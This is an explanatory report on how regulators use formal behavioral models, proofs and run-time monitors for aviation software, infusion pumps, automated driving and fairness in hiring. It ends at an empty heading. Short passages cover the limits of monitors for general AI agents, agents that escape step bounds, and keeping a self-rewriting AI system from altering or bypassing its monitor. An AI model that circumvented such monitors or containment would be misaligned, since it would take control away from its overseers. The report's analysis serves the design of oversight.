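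Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Level D does not require code coverage, so the project did not have to solve that problem. The original algorithm could also supply the correct answer for any test input, whereas correct answers are harder to obtain for a runway detector. Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the case, works for Collins.

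American and European experts are also writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

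The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates more on how developers build a network than on the network they install. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the finished product, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in input, and to show that the product meets them. A behavioral model would suit this approach because it also describes the product's behavior. But most of the characteristics on the FAA's list are statistical, and a rule about what the network must always or never do could not replace them.

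### Handing control to a verified backup

Run-time assurance makes it less important to know how a network reaches its decisions. A learned controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, the monitor switches control to a conventional backup. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are all ordinary software. Sha (2001) described the general design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

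The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks the rule. Suppose that a drone must stay at least 100 feet above the ground. Write v for its maximum rate of descent, τ for the time between reaching the switching height and the backup taking effect, a for the backup's upward acceleration, and e for the largest error in measured height. The monitor must switch at or above this height:

100 + e + v × τ + v² / (2a)

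With an error of 15 feet, a descent of 20 feet per second, a delay of 1 second and an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, the monitor must act by the time the drone reaches 160 feet. If the drone can descend at 60 feet per second, the monitor must act by 400 feet. Waiting until the drone reached 100 feet would be too late in both cases.

The backup must also bring the aircraft to a safe state from every state in which it could take over. Climbing away from the ground is dangerous if another aircraft is overhead, so the proof has to account for other aircraft or assume there are none.

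Like the insulin pump's monitor, this one can miss a danger if it shares a faulty sensor with the learned controller. The software must also prevent the learned controller from overwriting the monitor's memory or using up its processing time. Another rule should set when the learned controller regains control, or the two controllers might alternate rapidly near the limit.

Run-time assurance works only for dangers that simple software can detect. Even a perfect altitude monitor would not detect that a drone was about to land on the wrong runway. Monitors for general-purpose AI agents have the same limit.

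*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed run-time assurance and other safeguards. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring and new standards for AI. Manufacturers also cannot yet count on regulators to accept a lower assurance level for a learned component if they add a backup. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower the component's level just because it is part of a larger system.

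### Rewarding proof without requiring it

Proof was extra work under the Orange Book, and few vendors chose it. DO-333 lets proof replace work that the manufacturer would otherwise have to do, so Airbus and Dassault had reasons to adopt it even though no rule required them to. It is unclear how many other manufacturers have done the same, so the evidence shows that the incentive can work but not how often it does.

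The incentive to use formal proof depends on the cost of the work it replaces. Level A software is expensive to test, so permission to skip some of the tests is valuable. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that can already pass its own assessment with cheap tests would gain little from permission to replace them with a proof, unless the authorities first made the tests stricter.

When proof is optional, companies also tend to use it where it takes the least work. Airbus proved detailed requirements for individual functions, and most of the limits that Dassault checked were simple ranges. Neither company proved that its high-level requirements would keep an aircraft safe. A regulator that worries about a particular danger may therefore have to require evidence about that danger, even if it lets companies choose the method.

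Regulators also have to decide which tests a proof can replace. The committee that revised DO-178B first met in 2005 and approved the formal methods supplement, DO-333, in 2010. That supplement was written for software whose ordinary tests were already well established. Experts have not yet agreed on what the ordinary evidence should be for learned components at levels A and B. But the monitor and backup around a learned component are conventional software, so a manufacturer can already use DO-333 to replace some of the tests of that software with proof.

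## Medical devices and automated driving, where regulators have written models

Railway and aviation regulators mostly leave suppliers to write their own behavioral models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped write one for drug pumps and offered it to manufacturers. Governments working through the United Nations put formulas for avoiding collisions into a binding regulation on automated driving.

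### Pump failures and overloaded reviewers

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm.

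The problems affected many manufacturers and every type of pump. The most common were software defects, confusing screens, and mechanical or electrical failures. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could make the entered number ten times too large.

The FDA concluded from these figures that dealing with each failure separately had not worked. The figures do not give a failure rate or show how many of the events software caused. US hospitals and other healthcare facilities had more than two million external pumps in 2006.

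FDA reviewers also had little chance of finding software errors. *Verification of interactive software for medical devices* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 5,000 new devices a year needed the most common type of clearance. The responsible FDA center was fairly small and had 90 days for each review. It examined only the written submissions, which typically ran to tens of thousands of pages, and not the devices themselves.

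### A reference model for pain pumps

FDA staff and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had already started on another approach, a behavioral model for a whole class of products. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes the model, which covers patient-controlled pain pumps. These pumps deliver a painkiller at a steady base rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus.

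They planned to use the model for testing. Experts would agree on the requirements, and engineers would turn them into state machines and use a model checker to confirm that the state machines satisfied the safety rules. Software would then derive tests from the model, each a sequence of button presses and sensor signals with the expected response. The FDA could run the same tests on every manufacturer's pump without seeing its code. This would also work for a pump with a learned component, although tests that cover every state of the reference model could still miss most of the inputs the component might receive.

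The rules came from a list of hazards. Two of them limit the bolus:

- If the bolus would take the total dose above the programmed maximum, the pump must not deliver it.
- If the programmed delay since the last bolus has not passed, the pump must not deliver another.

Under a third rule, the pump "may" deliver the bolus in all other cases. The written requirements are stricter because they require delivery in those cases. As in the insulin example, the difference matters because a pump that never delivered a bolus would satisfy the weaker version.

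Another rule concerns air bubbles, which can kill a patient. When the sensor detects air, the pump must stop before it can push the bubble through the tube. Write V for the volume of the tube, S for the pump's maximum speed and p for the possible error in that speed. The time available for stopping is:

V / (S + p × S)

If the tube holds 1 milliliter and the pump's top speed is 10 milliliters per minute, give or take 10 percent, the pump could run at 11 milliliters per minute. It then has 1/11 of a minute, or about 5.5 seconds. With a tube half that size it has 2.7 seconds, so the requirement specifies the smallest tube that anyone could attach.

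The model relied on several assumptions about the pump's environment. A clinician who entered the wrong drug concentration or maximum dose could cause an overdose without the pump breaking any rule. The pump also can't detect a child or a pet pulling on the tubing, only effects such as air or a blockage.

### How many safety requirements became formulas

By 2011 the project had 97 safety requirements for pain pumps. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues tried to check the FDA's model against them in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011). They translated the model by hand into a form with exact timing, which had more than 50 states and 100 transitions, and sorted the requirements into four groups.

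| Requirements | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Proved on the model | No bolus during the start-up self-test |
| 23 | Possible to formalize, but the model lacked the necessary detail | Recalculate the remaining drug at the start of every bolus |
| 31 | Not suited to formal rules; engineers can check them on the finished pump | Put the date and time on each log entry |
| 23 | Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | Interruptions at low flow "should be minimal" |

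The researchers had to change the FDA's pump model before it satisfied all 20 rules they checked. One rule required repeated alerts whenever the pump was waiting for someone to enter a setting. The model lacked these alerts for some settings, perhaps because its designers had left them to the screen software, which was outside the model. The researchers added the missing timeouts.

They also had to narrow some requirements. One was that the pump must sound an alarm when the calculated volume of drug falls to a set level. The part of the model they were checking did not calculate the volume, so they proved only that the alarm sounds once another component reports a low volume. If that component reported it too late, the proof would still hold and the patient could run out of painkiller.

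A more detailed model might have allowed proofs of another 23 requirements, and the count gives a rule about overdoses the same weight as one about log entries, so it does not follow that only a fifth of pump safety can be put into formulas. Still, more than half of the requirements were unsuitable for proof, even though FDA staff had helped to prepare them and the pump was fairly simple.

Kim and colleagues then generated code from the model and ran it on the hardware of a used pump. When they paused the pump for longer than the limit, it raised the required alarm. They had to write by hand the code that connected the model to the buttons, sensors and motor, which they considered the most error-prone part of the work. Two of the FDA staff who had worked on the 2007 model co-wrote the paper.

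### Checking pumps already on the market

In the first studies, researchers checked the regulator's own model. Masci and colleagues applied the FDA's requirements to a commercial pain pump, for which they built a formal model of the user interface from the pump's behavior and documentation.

Formalizing the requirements exposed ambiguities before anyone checked the pump. One requirement was that "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation." This could mean that each action needs confirmation or that only the two together do. The researchers asked the FDA, which confirmed the first reading. Another requirement covered a pump paused for "more than t minutes" but didn't specify what should happen at exactly t minutes.

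The researchers then proved that the modeled interface satisfied the rule about confirmation, but they had to decide what counted as confirmation on this pump. To switch off and reset the pump, a user holds down one button for three seconds while the screen shows a countdown. The researchers treated the countdown as confirmation. An assessor who required a second button press would have reached the opposite result from the same formula.

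Some formulas had very little content. For example, the requirement that "the flow rate for the pump shall be programmable" became a single undefined term, "flow rate programmable", which was left for each manufacturer to interpret. Kim and colleagues had classed a similar requirement as impossible to formalize. The two teams disagreed mainly about whether such a formula is worth writing.

Formal models have revealed faults in commercial medical devices. Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues, in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, modeled nine devices from six manufacturers and found 30 design problems that could lead users into dangerous errors. They reproduced the problems on the real devices, some of which were in use in American and British hospitals. On one device, the decimal point had no effect above a certain value, so a user who typed 100.1 got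 1,001 without warning. On others, one key press too many changed the setting from its maximum to its minimum, or the reverse. In a safety notice about this second fault, a manufacturer described users accidentally setting insulin pumps to the maximum bolus, which in one case caused severe low blood sugar.

These devices had passed regulatory review, so the studies show that formal models can find faults that existing reviews miss. Formal models may not have been the only way to find these faults. Ordinary usability tests might have caught the ignored decimal point, but the researchers did not run any for comparison.

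### A voluntary model and a recommended safety case

The FDA never made the reference model a condition of approval. Its 2010 paper described the model as one manufacturers "can use or adapt". The project's website, the University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, suggests that manufacturers check parts of their designs against the model before submitting a product for review. The agency's accounts of the project do not give the number of manufacturers that did so.

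Arney and colleagues had foreseen part of the difficulty. They wrote that the FDA could not build a model for every device coming to market, since there were about 15,000 medical device manufacturers. They hoped to convince companies that formal methods would make software faster and cheaper to develop. At the time, their only evidence was one model, which they had not yet compared with any commercial pump.

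In its final guidance on infusion pumps, issued in December 2014, the FDA asks for a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case. The guidance lists hazards and possible causes, from kinked tubes to wrongly set alarm priorities, but does not prescribe a format for the argument. The FDA also asks for a static analysis of all the pump's software.

If a pump recommends doses, the manufacturer should also submit the dosing algorithm "in symbolic form", define every parameter, and justify the algorithm with clinical data or other evidence. For a conventional dose calculator, the symbolic form is a formula that an assessor can check. For a trained network, the assessor would learn much more from rules that limit the doses than from the network's symbolic form.

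All of this is a recommendation. In 2010 the agency intended to turn the draft into a regulation requiring manufacturers to follow it or do something equivalent, but under the 2014 text they may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA tested safety cases on 30 infusion pump submissions between 2010 and 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps gained clearance, fewer companies withdrew, and review times did not change significantly, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. These results suggest that reviewers could handle the new format, but they do not show that patients were safer, because the agency compared administrative results rather than injuries. The FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and reported better findings over time, but so much changed at once that nobody could tell which changes had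 helped.

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, regulates the development process. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause: class A for no injury, class B for minor injury, and class C for serious injury or death. For class C, the manufacturer must document the requirements, architecture and detailed design, verify each unit of code, test the integrated system and manage later changes. A company could meet many of these requirements with a formal model, but it can also meet them with prose, reviews and ordinary tests. Arney and colleagues criticized such standards for focusing on how companies develop software instead of on the software's properties.

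### Approving future changes to a learning device

A medical device with a learned component may improve when its manufacturer retrains it on new data. Under the usual American rules, a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without asking again. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, calls for a plan with three parts:

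- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The protocol covers the data for training and testing, the method of retraining, the pass marks for a new version and the procedure for updating devices in use. The maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain its network every six months and release the new version only if it keeps glucose in the target range at least as often as the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The maker would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted to extend the controller to young children, a use not included in the plan.

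A program could check some of these conditions, including the pass mark and whether the company used the right test data. But the agency does not require companies to write the conditions in a formal language. A new version could also reach the pass mark and still make a dangerous error that the old one never made. If the plan included a behavioral model, the company could run the same rules on each version and reject any that broke a prohibition, whatever its average score. The company would write the rules only once, so they would take less work per version than rules for a device that never changes.

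### A formula for avoidable collisions

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver's attention is elsewhere. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

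A regulator cannot demand that such a car never hit anything, because another car may cut in so closely that nobody could stop in time. It has to separate the collisions that count as failures from the rest. Regulation 157 does this with a formula for the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If v is the closing speed in meters per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds:

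v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take effect, and the 6 is a deceleration of 6 m/s². A car that brakes at this rate covers v²/12 meters relative to the other car before their speeds match. Dividing this distance by v gives the first term.

Suppose the automated car is traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a car moving at 9 m/s cuts in. The closing speed is 6 m/s, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 meters. The system must avoid a collision if the other car cuts in 6 meters ahead, but the formula does not require it to do so if the car cuts in 4 meters ahead.

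The regulation also specifies that the distance is measured when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. With these details, a program can decide from accurate records of both cars whether a collision broke the rule. The formula is therefore a binding, machine-checkable behavioral model for one maneuver.

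The model treats the automated system as a single unit, so it doesn't matter whether a learned component recognized the other car. If the camera software noticed the car too late and the cars collided, the system would fail. On a test track, engineers can measure both cars' positions independently, which avoids the weakness of a monitor that relies on the system's own sensors. The result still applies only to the cut-ins that engineers tested.

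### Two models of a competent driver

An annex to Regulation 157 gives guidance for a wider range of situations, including a car ahead that brakes suddenly or swerves and reveals an obstacle. It contains two mathematical models of a competent, careful driver. An assessor can simulate a situation with one of the models, and if the modeled driver avoids the collision, the automated system should too.

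In the first model, the driver reacts only to an emergency. Once another car has moved 0.375 meters sideways from the center of its lane, the driver spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk and another 0.75 seconds getting to the brake. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 6.9 meters before this driver starts braking and by about 4.1 meters during braking. To avoid a collision, the other car must therefore be at least 11 meters ahead when it starts to drift across. To measure the binding formula's distance from roughly the same starting point, we add the 4.3 meters by which the gap closes during 0.72 seconds of visible movement to the 5.1 meters above, which gives 9.4 meters. On this rough comparison, the regulation requires slightly better performance from the machine than the modeled driver achieves.

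The second model, which came from the European Commission's research center, can anticipate danger and brake gently. It compares the gap with two distances. Write v for the car's own speed and u for the speed of the car that is cutting in:

- Comfortable gap: 0.75 × v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2 meters.
- Unsafe gap: 0.75 × v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7) meters.

The modeled driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. In the model, the other car could brake at 7 m/s², while the driver's own car can brake comfortably at 4 m/s² and at most at 6 m/s². The driver does nothing when the gap is larger than the comfortable one, and brakes progressively harder as it shrinks toward the unsafe one.

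The two models can give different results for the same event, because a driver who starts slowing early may avoid a crash that a driver who waits for an emergency cannot. A regulator that accepts both has to decide which applies when they differ. The parameters also describe a competent driver only if real competent drivers behave that way. This cannot be proved mathematically and has to be checked against recordings of real cut-ins that show when each driver braked.

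### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a more general set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines safe distances ahead and to the side, sets rules for right of way, and requires caution where the view is blocked. A car that is closer to another than the safe distance must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking. The researchers proved by induction that if every driver follows the rules and perceives the road correctly, no collisions occur. If somebody breaks the rules, RSS can be used to identify who was responsible.

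The best-known rule gives the minimum distance behind another car in the same lane. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes:

d = v₁ × t + a × t²/2 + (v₁ + a × t)²/(2 × b₁) − v₂²/(2 × b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b₁ is the minimum braking it will apply afterward, and b₂ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

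Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s². In that first second it travels 20 + 1 = 21 meters and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 meters to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 meters. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

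If the formula assumes that the rear car brakes at 6 meters per second squared instead of 4, that car needs only 40.3 meters to stop after the first second, and the safe distance falls to about 36 meters. A car that follows at 40 meters, or two seconds behind, breaks the rule when the value is 4 and obeys it when the value is 6. A company that chose its own value could therefore turn a violation into compliance by changing it, with no change in the logged behavior, so a regulator that used the formula would have to set or approve the parameters.

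A longer gap protects against weak brakes and wet roads, but other drivers tend to move into it, and the automated car then has to drop back. Raising b₁ to 6 is justified only if the car can brake that hard whenever the rule applies.

The proof also depends on how the front car brakes. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost at once instead of in 25 meters, the rear car has only 56.5 meters in which to stop. Braking at only the guaranteed 4 m/s², it needs 81.5 meters, so it would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) even though it had kept the required distance. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² would stop in time, but the rule does not require such brakes.

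RSS suits run-time checking because its formula needs only speeds and distances, but a monitor that uses it cannot protect a motorcyclist the cameras have missed. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumptions such models must make about other road users, including their maximum braking, but does not set the values.

At 60 km/h, RSS can be compared directly with Regulation 157, which at that speed requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds behind the car in front.

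| Rule | Distance at 60 km/h, both cars at the same speed |
|---|---|
| Regulation 157, minimum following distance | 26.7 m |
| Regulation 157, comfortable gap in the second driver model | 29.4 m |
| RSS with rear braking of 6 m/s² | 29.3 m |
| RSS with rear braking of 4 m/s² | 43.9 m |

A car that kept exactly the minimum distance in Regulation 157 would violate RSS with either value. The driver model in the regulation's annex would also start to brake gently if another car cut in at that distance. These rules have different purposes, so the differences are not errors. But an authority that asked manufacturers only for "a formal model of safe following" could receive mathematically exact models whose following distances differ by 17 meters.

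### The 2026 rules for fully automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. These systems may have to deal with junctions, pedestrians and roadworks, a broader task than lane keeping on a motorway. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles' performance in service.

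The competent driver is still the benchmark, but the new rules rely much less on formulas. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft emphasized a safety case and did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to session reports on the website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

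This resembles the British move from compulsory proof to safety cases, and one reason is probably the same. Negotiators could write a formula for a car cutting in on a motorway because a few measurable quantities describe the situation, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a pedestrian at the curb is about to step out. A manufacturer can still use RSS or the driver models as evidence in its safety case, but it chooses the model and its parameters, and the authority must judge whether they are strict enough.

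The forum adopted two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation for approving vehicles. That may explain why reports disagree about the starting date. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Guidance on how to interpret the rules was still in draft in the middle of the year. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it covers what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities can apply the rules consistently. Regulators could add reference models with agreed parameters to this guidance without changing the regulations.

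The rules also require each vehicle to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. If the records include speeds and distances, an authority could run the same following-distance check, with parameters it chooses, on every manufacturer's vehicles after they enter service. However, a car that failed to detect an obstacle might also fail to record it.

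## What theory says can be proved, monitored or tested

There are mathematical limits on what a proof, a run-time monitor or a test can establish about a system. Some matter less to a regulator than their wording suggests, but others determine which uses of a behavioral model can work for a particular rule.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever orders a forbidden dose. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives another example, whether a program ever enters a predefined harmful state. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as how many lines it has.

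In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use the theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs will always be acceptable. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why with an example of a program that defeats its own checker.

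No checker can correctly label every pump program "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose one could. An engineer could then write a pump program that runs the checker on a copy of the program's own code. If the answer is "safe", the program delivers a forbidden dose. If the answer is "unsafe", the program never delivers one. The checker is wrong about this program either way.

Engineers can still prove that a particular program obeys a rule, as those of SHOLIS and Paris line 14 did. A checker can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "unknown". Such a checker is good enough for a regulator that refuses approval whenever the provider cannot supply a proof. The regulator would reject some safe products, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it would approve an unsafe one.

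The theorem also does not apply to bounded systems. An ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of calculations and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all, but there are far too many. If the insulin network receives the last 12 glucose readings, each a whole number from 0 to 511, it has 2¹⁰⁸ possible inputs. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10¹⁶ years. Verification tools use faster methods, but the computation they need also rises steeply with the size of the network.

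Developers can instead design a system so that its properties are easy to prove. They can start with parts that provably obey a rule and combine them only in ways that ensure the whole system obeys it too. They can also add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a default known to be acceptable, much as the insulin monitor replaces a forbidden dose with no dose. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining "acceptable".

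They also warn that agents can bring the problem back. A language model that writes a limited number of words always finishes, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. Applying a rule to each answer separately also guarantees nothing about the whole sequence. Limiting the number of steps makes the agent a bounded system again.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, disputes how much the appeal to bounded systems achieves. Checking one fixed, finite system may be possible in principle but take too long. A certificate for today's version may not hold after the system rewrites itself, and no procedure can predict for every self-rewriting system whether the certificate will still hold. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that AI cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time.

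That conclusion matters most for systems that change after approval without another check. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and a developer can keep the monitor outside the part that changes. A proof about the monitor then still holds when the rest of the system changes, provided the system cannot alter or bypass the monitor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this kind of containment but regards it as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. Losing generality is not a drawback for an insulin pump.

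### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a run-time monitor can enforce. Schneider's monitor sees each step of a single run and can stop the system before a forbidden step. It has no information about future steps or other runs.

Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a term narrower than everyday "safety" that means rules that something bad never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. Both prohibitions for the insulin pump are safety properties, because the monitor can identify a forbidden dose from the current reading and the earlier doses.

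A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. For example, every rejected loan applicant who asks for a human review eventually gets one. Nobody can find a violation in a log, because the review might still happen after the log ends. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

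A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. If the lender must complete the review within 30 days, a log can show that it missed the deadline. However, a monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the software stops. Schneider notes that such a monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because it can stop the program before the step that would exceed the limit.

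The same problem affects the insulin company's rule that the pump must deliver a dose or sound an alarm within ten minutes. A monitor can enforce this rule if it has its own alarm, but not if it can only block doses. A regulator that requires run-time checking therefore has to specify what the monitor must be able to do, as well as which rules it applies.

Several monitors used together enforce all of their prohibitions, so a standards body could supply one and the provider another. A monitor that applies a stricter rule than the law does will still keep the system compliant, though it may make the system less useful.

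Schneider also explains how a correct monitor can fail because of how its terms are defined. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program could send a message, and some of these may be hard to find.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some requirements apply to a system's runs taken together, not to each run individually. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these requirements hyperproperties, in a paper titled *Hyperproperties*. For example, the log of a single run is enough to check whether the average response time in that run was below one second, but not whether the average over all runs is, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

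Equal treatment of job applicants is a hyperproperty. If screening software rejects a woman with six years of experience, the record of that decision does not show whether the software would have rejected a man with the same application. By contrast, a dose of 11 units breaks the four-hour limit whatever happened to other patients.

A tester can make the missing comparison by resubmitting the application with only the applicant's sex changed. If the result changes, those two runs prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that engineers can adapt ordinary proof methods to rules like this one, where a fixed number of runs is enough to reveal a violation. But software that penalizes career breaks could disadvantage many women without breaking the rule, because both versions of the application could still get the same result.

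Hyperproperties also complicate approval. If a system's permitted actions satisfy an ordinary rule, a product that takes only some of those actions satisfies it too. But a product can take only permitted actions and still violate equal treatment. For example, a behavioral model might allow screening software either to invite a qualified applicant or to refer the application to a recruiter. Software that invites every qualified man and refers every qualified woman would comply with the model in every run.

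A monitor can partly overcome this limit by storing earlier decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares each new case with past ones and raises an alarm if similar people received different results. It also lists the earlier cases for a person to examine. The monitor needs no access to the model's internals, and it worked with networks of more than 350 million parameters, taking at most a few seconds per decision. Models trained to treat similar inputs alike still produced many violations.

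In effect, this monitor treats the whole history of decisions as a single run. Once two similar applicants have received different results, no later decision can undo the violation. The monitor could withhold the second decision, but the first applicant may be the one the software treated badly. A record without violations doesn't prove that the model is fair, because two similar applicants whom it would treat differently may not have both applied yet.

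Someone also has to define "similar". If an employer invites everyone who scores at least 80 on a test, applicants with 79 and 80 are very similar but get different results. A strict rule applied to every possible pair would forbid any cut-off. Gupta and colleagues give this problem near boundaries as one reason to monitor the cases that occur instead of requiring a model to pass for all inputs.

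Other fairness rules compare groups, for example by requiring the software to invite men and women at similar rates. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) points out that such rules need statistics, which ordinary state-machine monitors cannot compute. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that calculates the rates as decisions arrive and warns when the gap exceeds a limit. They tried it on a public content moderation database. In December 2025, the Google Play Store automatically moderated more than 90 percent of reported Italian and English content, while the share for German often fell below 80 percent but approached 100 percent on weekends.

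A warning of this kind identifies a pattern across decisions but doesn't show that any particular decision was wrong. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and when there are few decisions, a gap can arise by chance. Group fairness is therefore better suited to testing and continued monitoring than to a rule that blocks individual decisions.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

A regulator that wanted a machine-checkable fairness rule would also have to choose between definitions that can contradict each other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examined three reasonable conditions for software that estimates probabilities:

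- A score means the same thing in each group, so that of the people who score 0.8, about 80 percent in each group turn out to have the predicted trait.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the trait receive the same average score in each group.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three fairness conditions for software that estimates how likely people are to have some trait. The estimates should match the trait's actual frequency within each group, people who have the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. The paper proves that software can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups. It can come close to all three only if it is close to one of those special cases. The theorem also applies to human judges.

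A hypothetical hiring tool shows the conflict. It estimates each applicant's probability of doing well in the job as either 0.8 or 0.2. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 would do well | 20, of whom 16 would do well |
| Applicants who score 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 would do well | 80, of whom 16 would do well |
| Average score of those who would do well | 0.68 | 0.50 |
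| Average score of those who would not | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, so the tool meets the first condition. But capable applicants in group B score much lower on average than equally capable applicants in group A. If the company raised their scores to close the gap, a score of 0.8 would no longer mean 80 percent in both groups.

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which can be true even when the error rates differ.

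Legislators have mostly left open how to measure bias. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), neither the AI Act nor its July amendments specify a method. New York City requires employers to compare selection rates, but *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that a hiring tool can pass such an audit while other forms of discrimination persist. If the vendors of the tool's components each aim to meet a different definition of fairness, the complete tool may satisfy none of them.

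*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that European courts judge discrimination case by case, so none of these formulas would be decisive. A court can find a system unlawful even if it passes a fairness measure, or accept a disadvantage that is proportionate and serves a legitimate aim. A formal fairness rule can help an assessor find cases to investigate, but passing it should not count as proof that a hiring system is lawful.

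### Testing for rare failures

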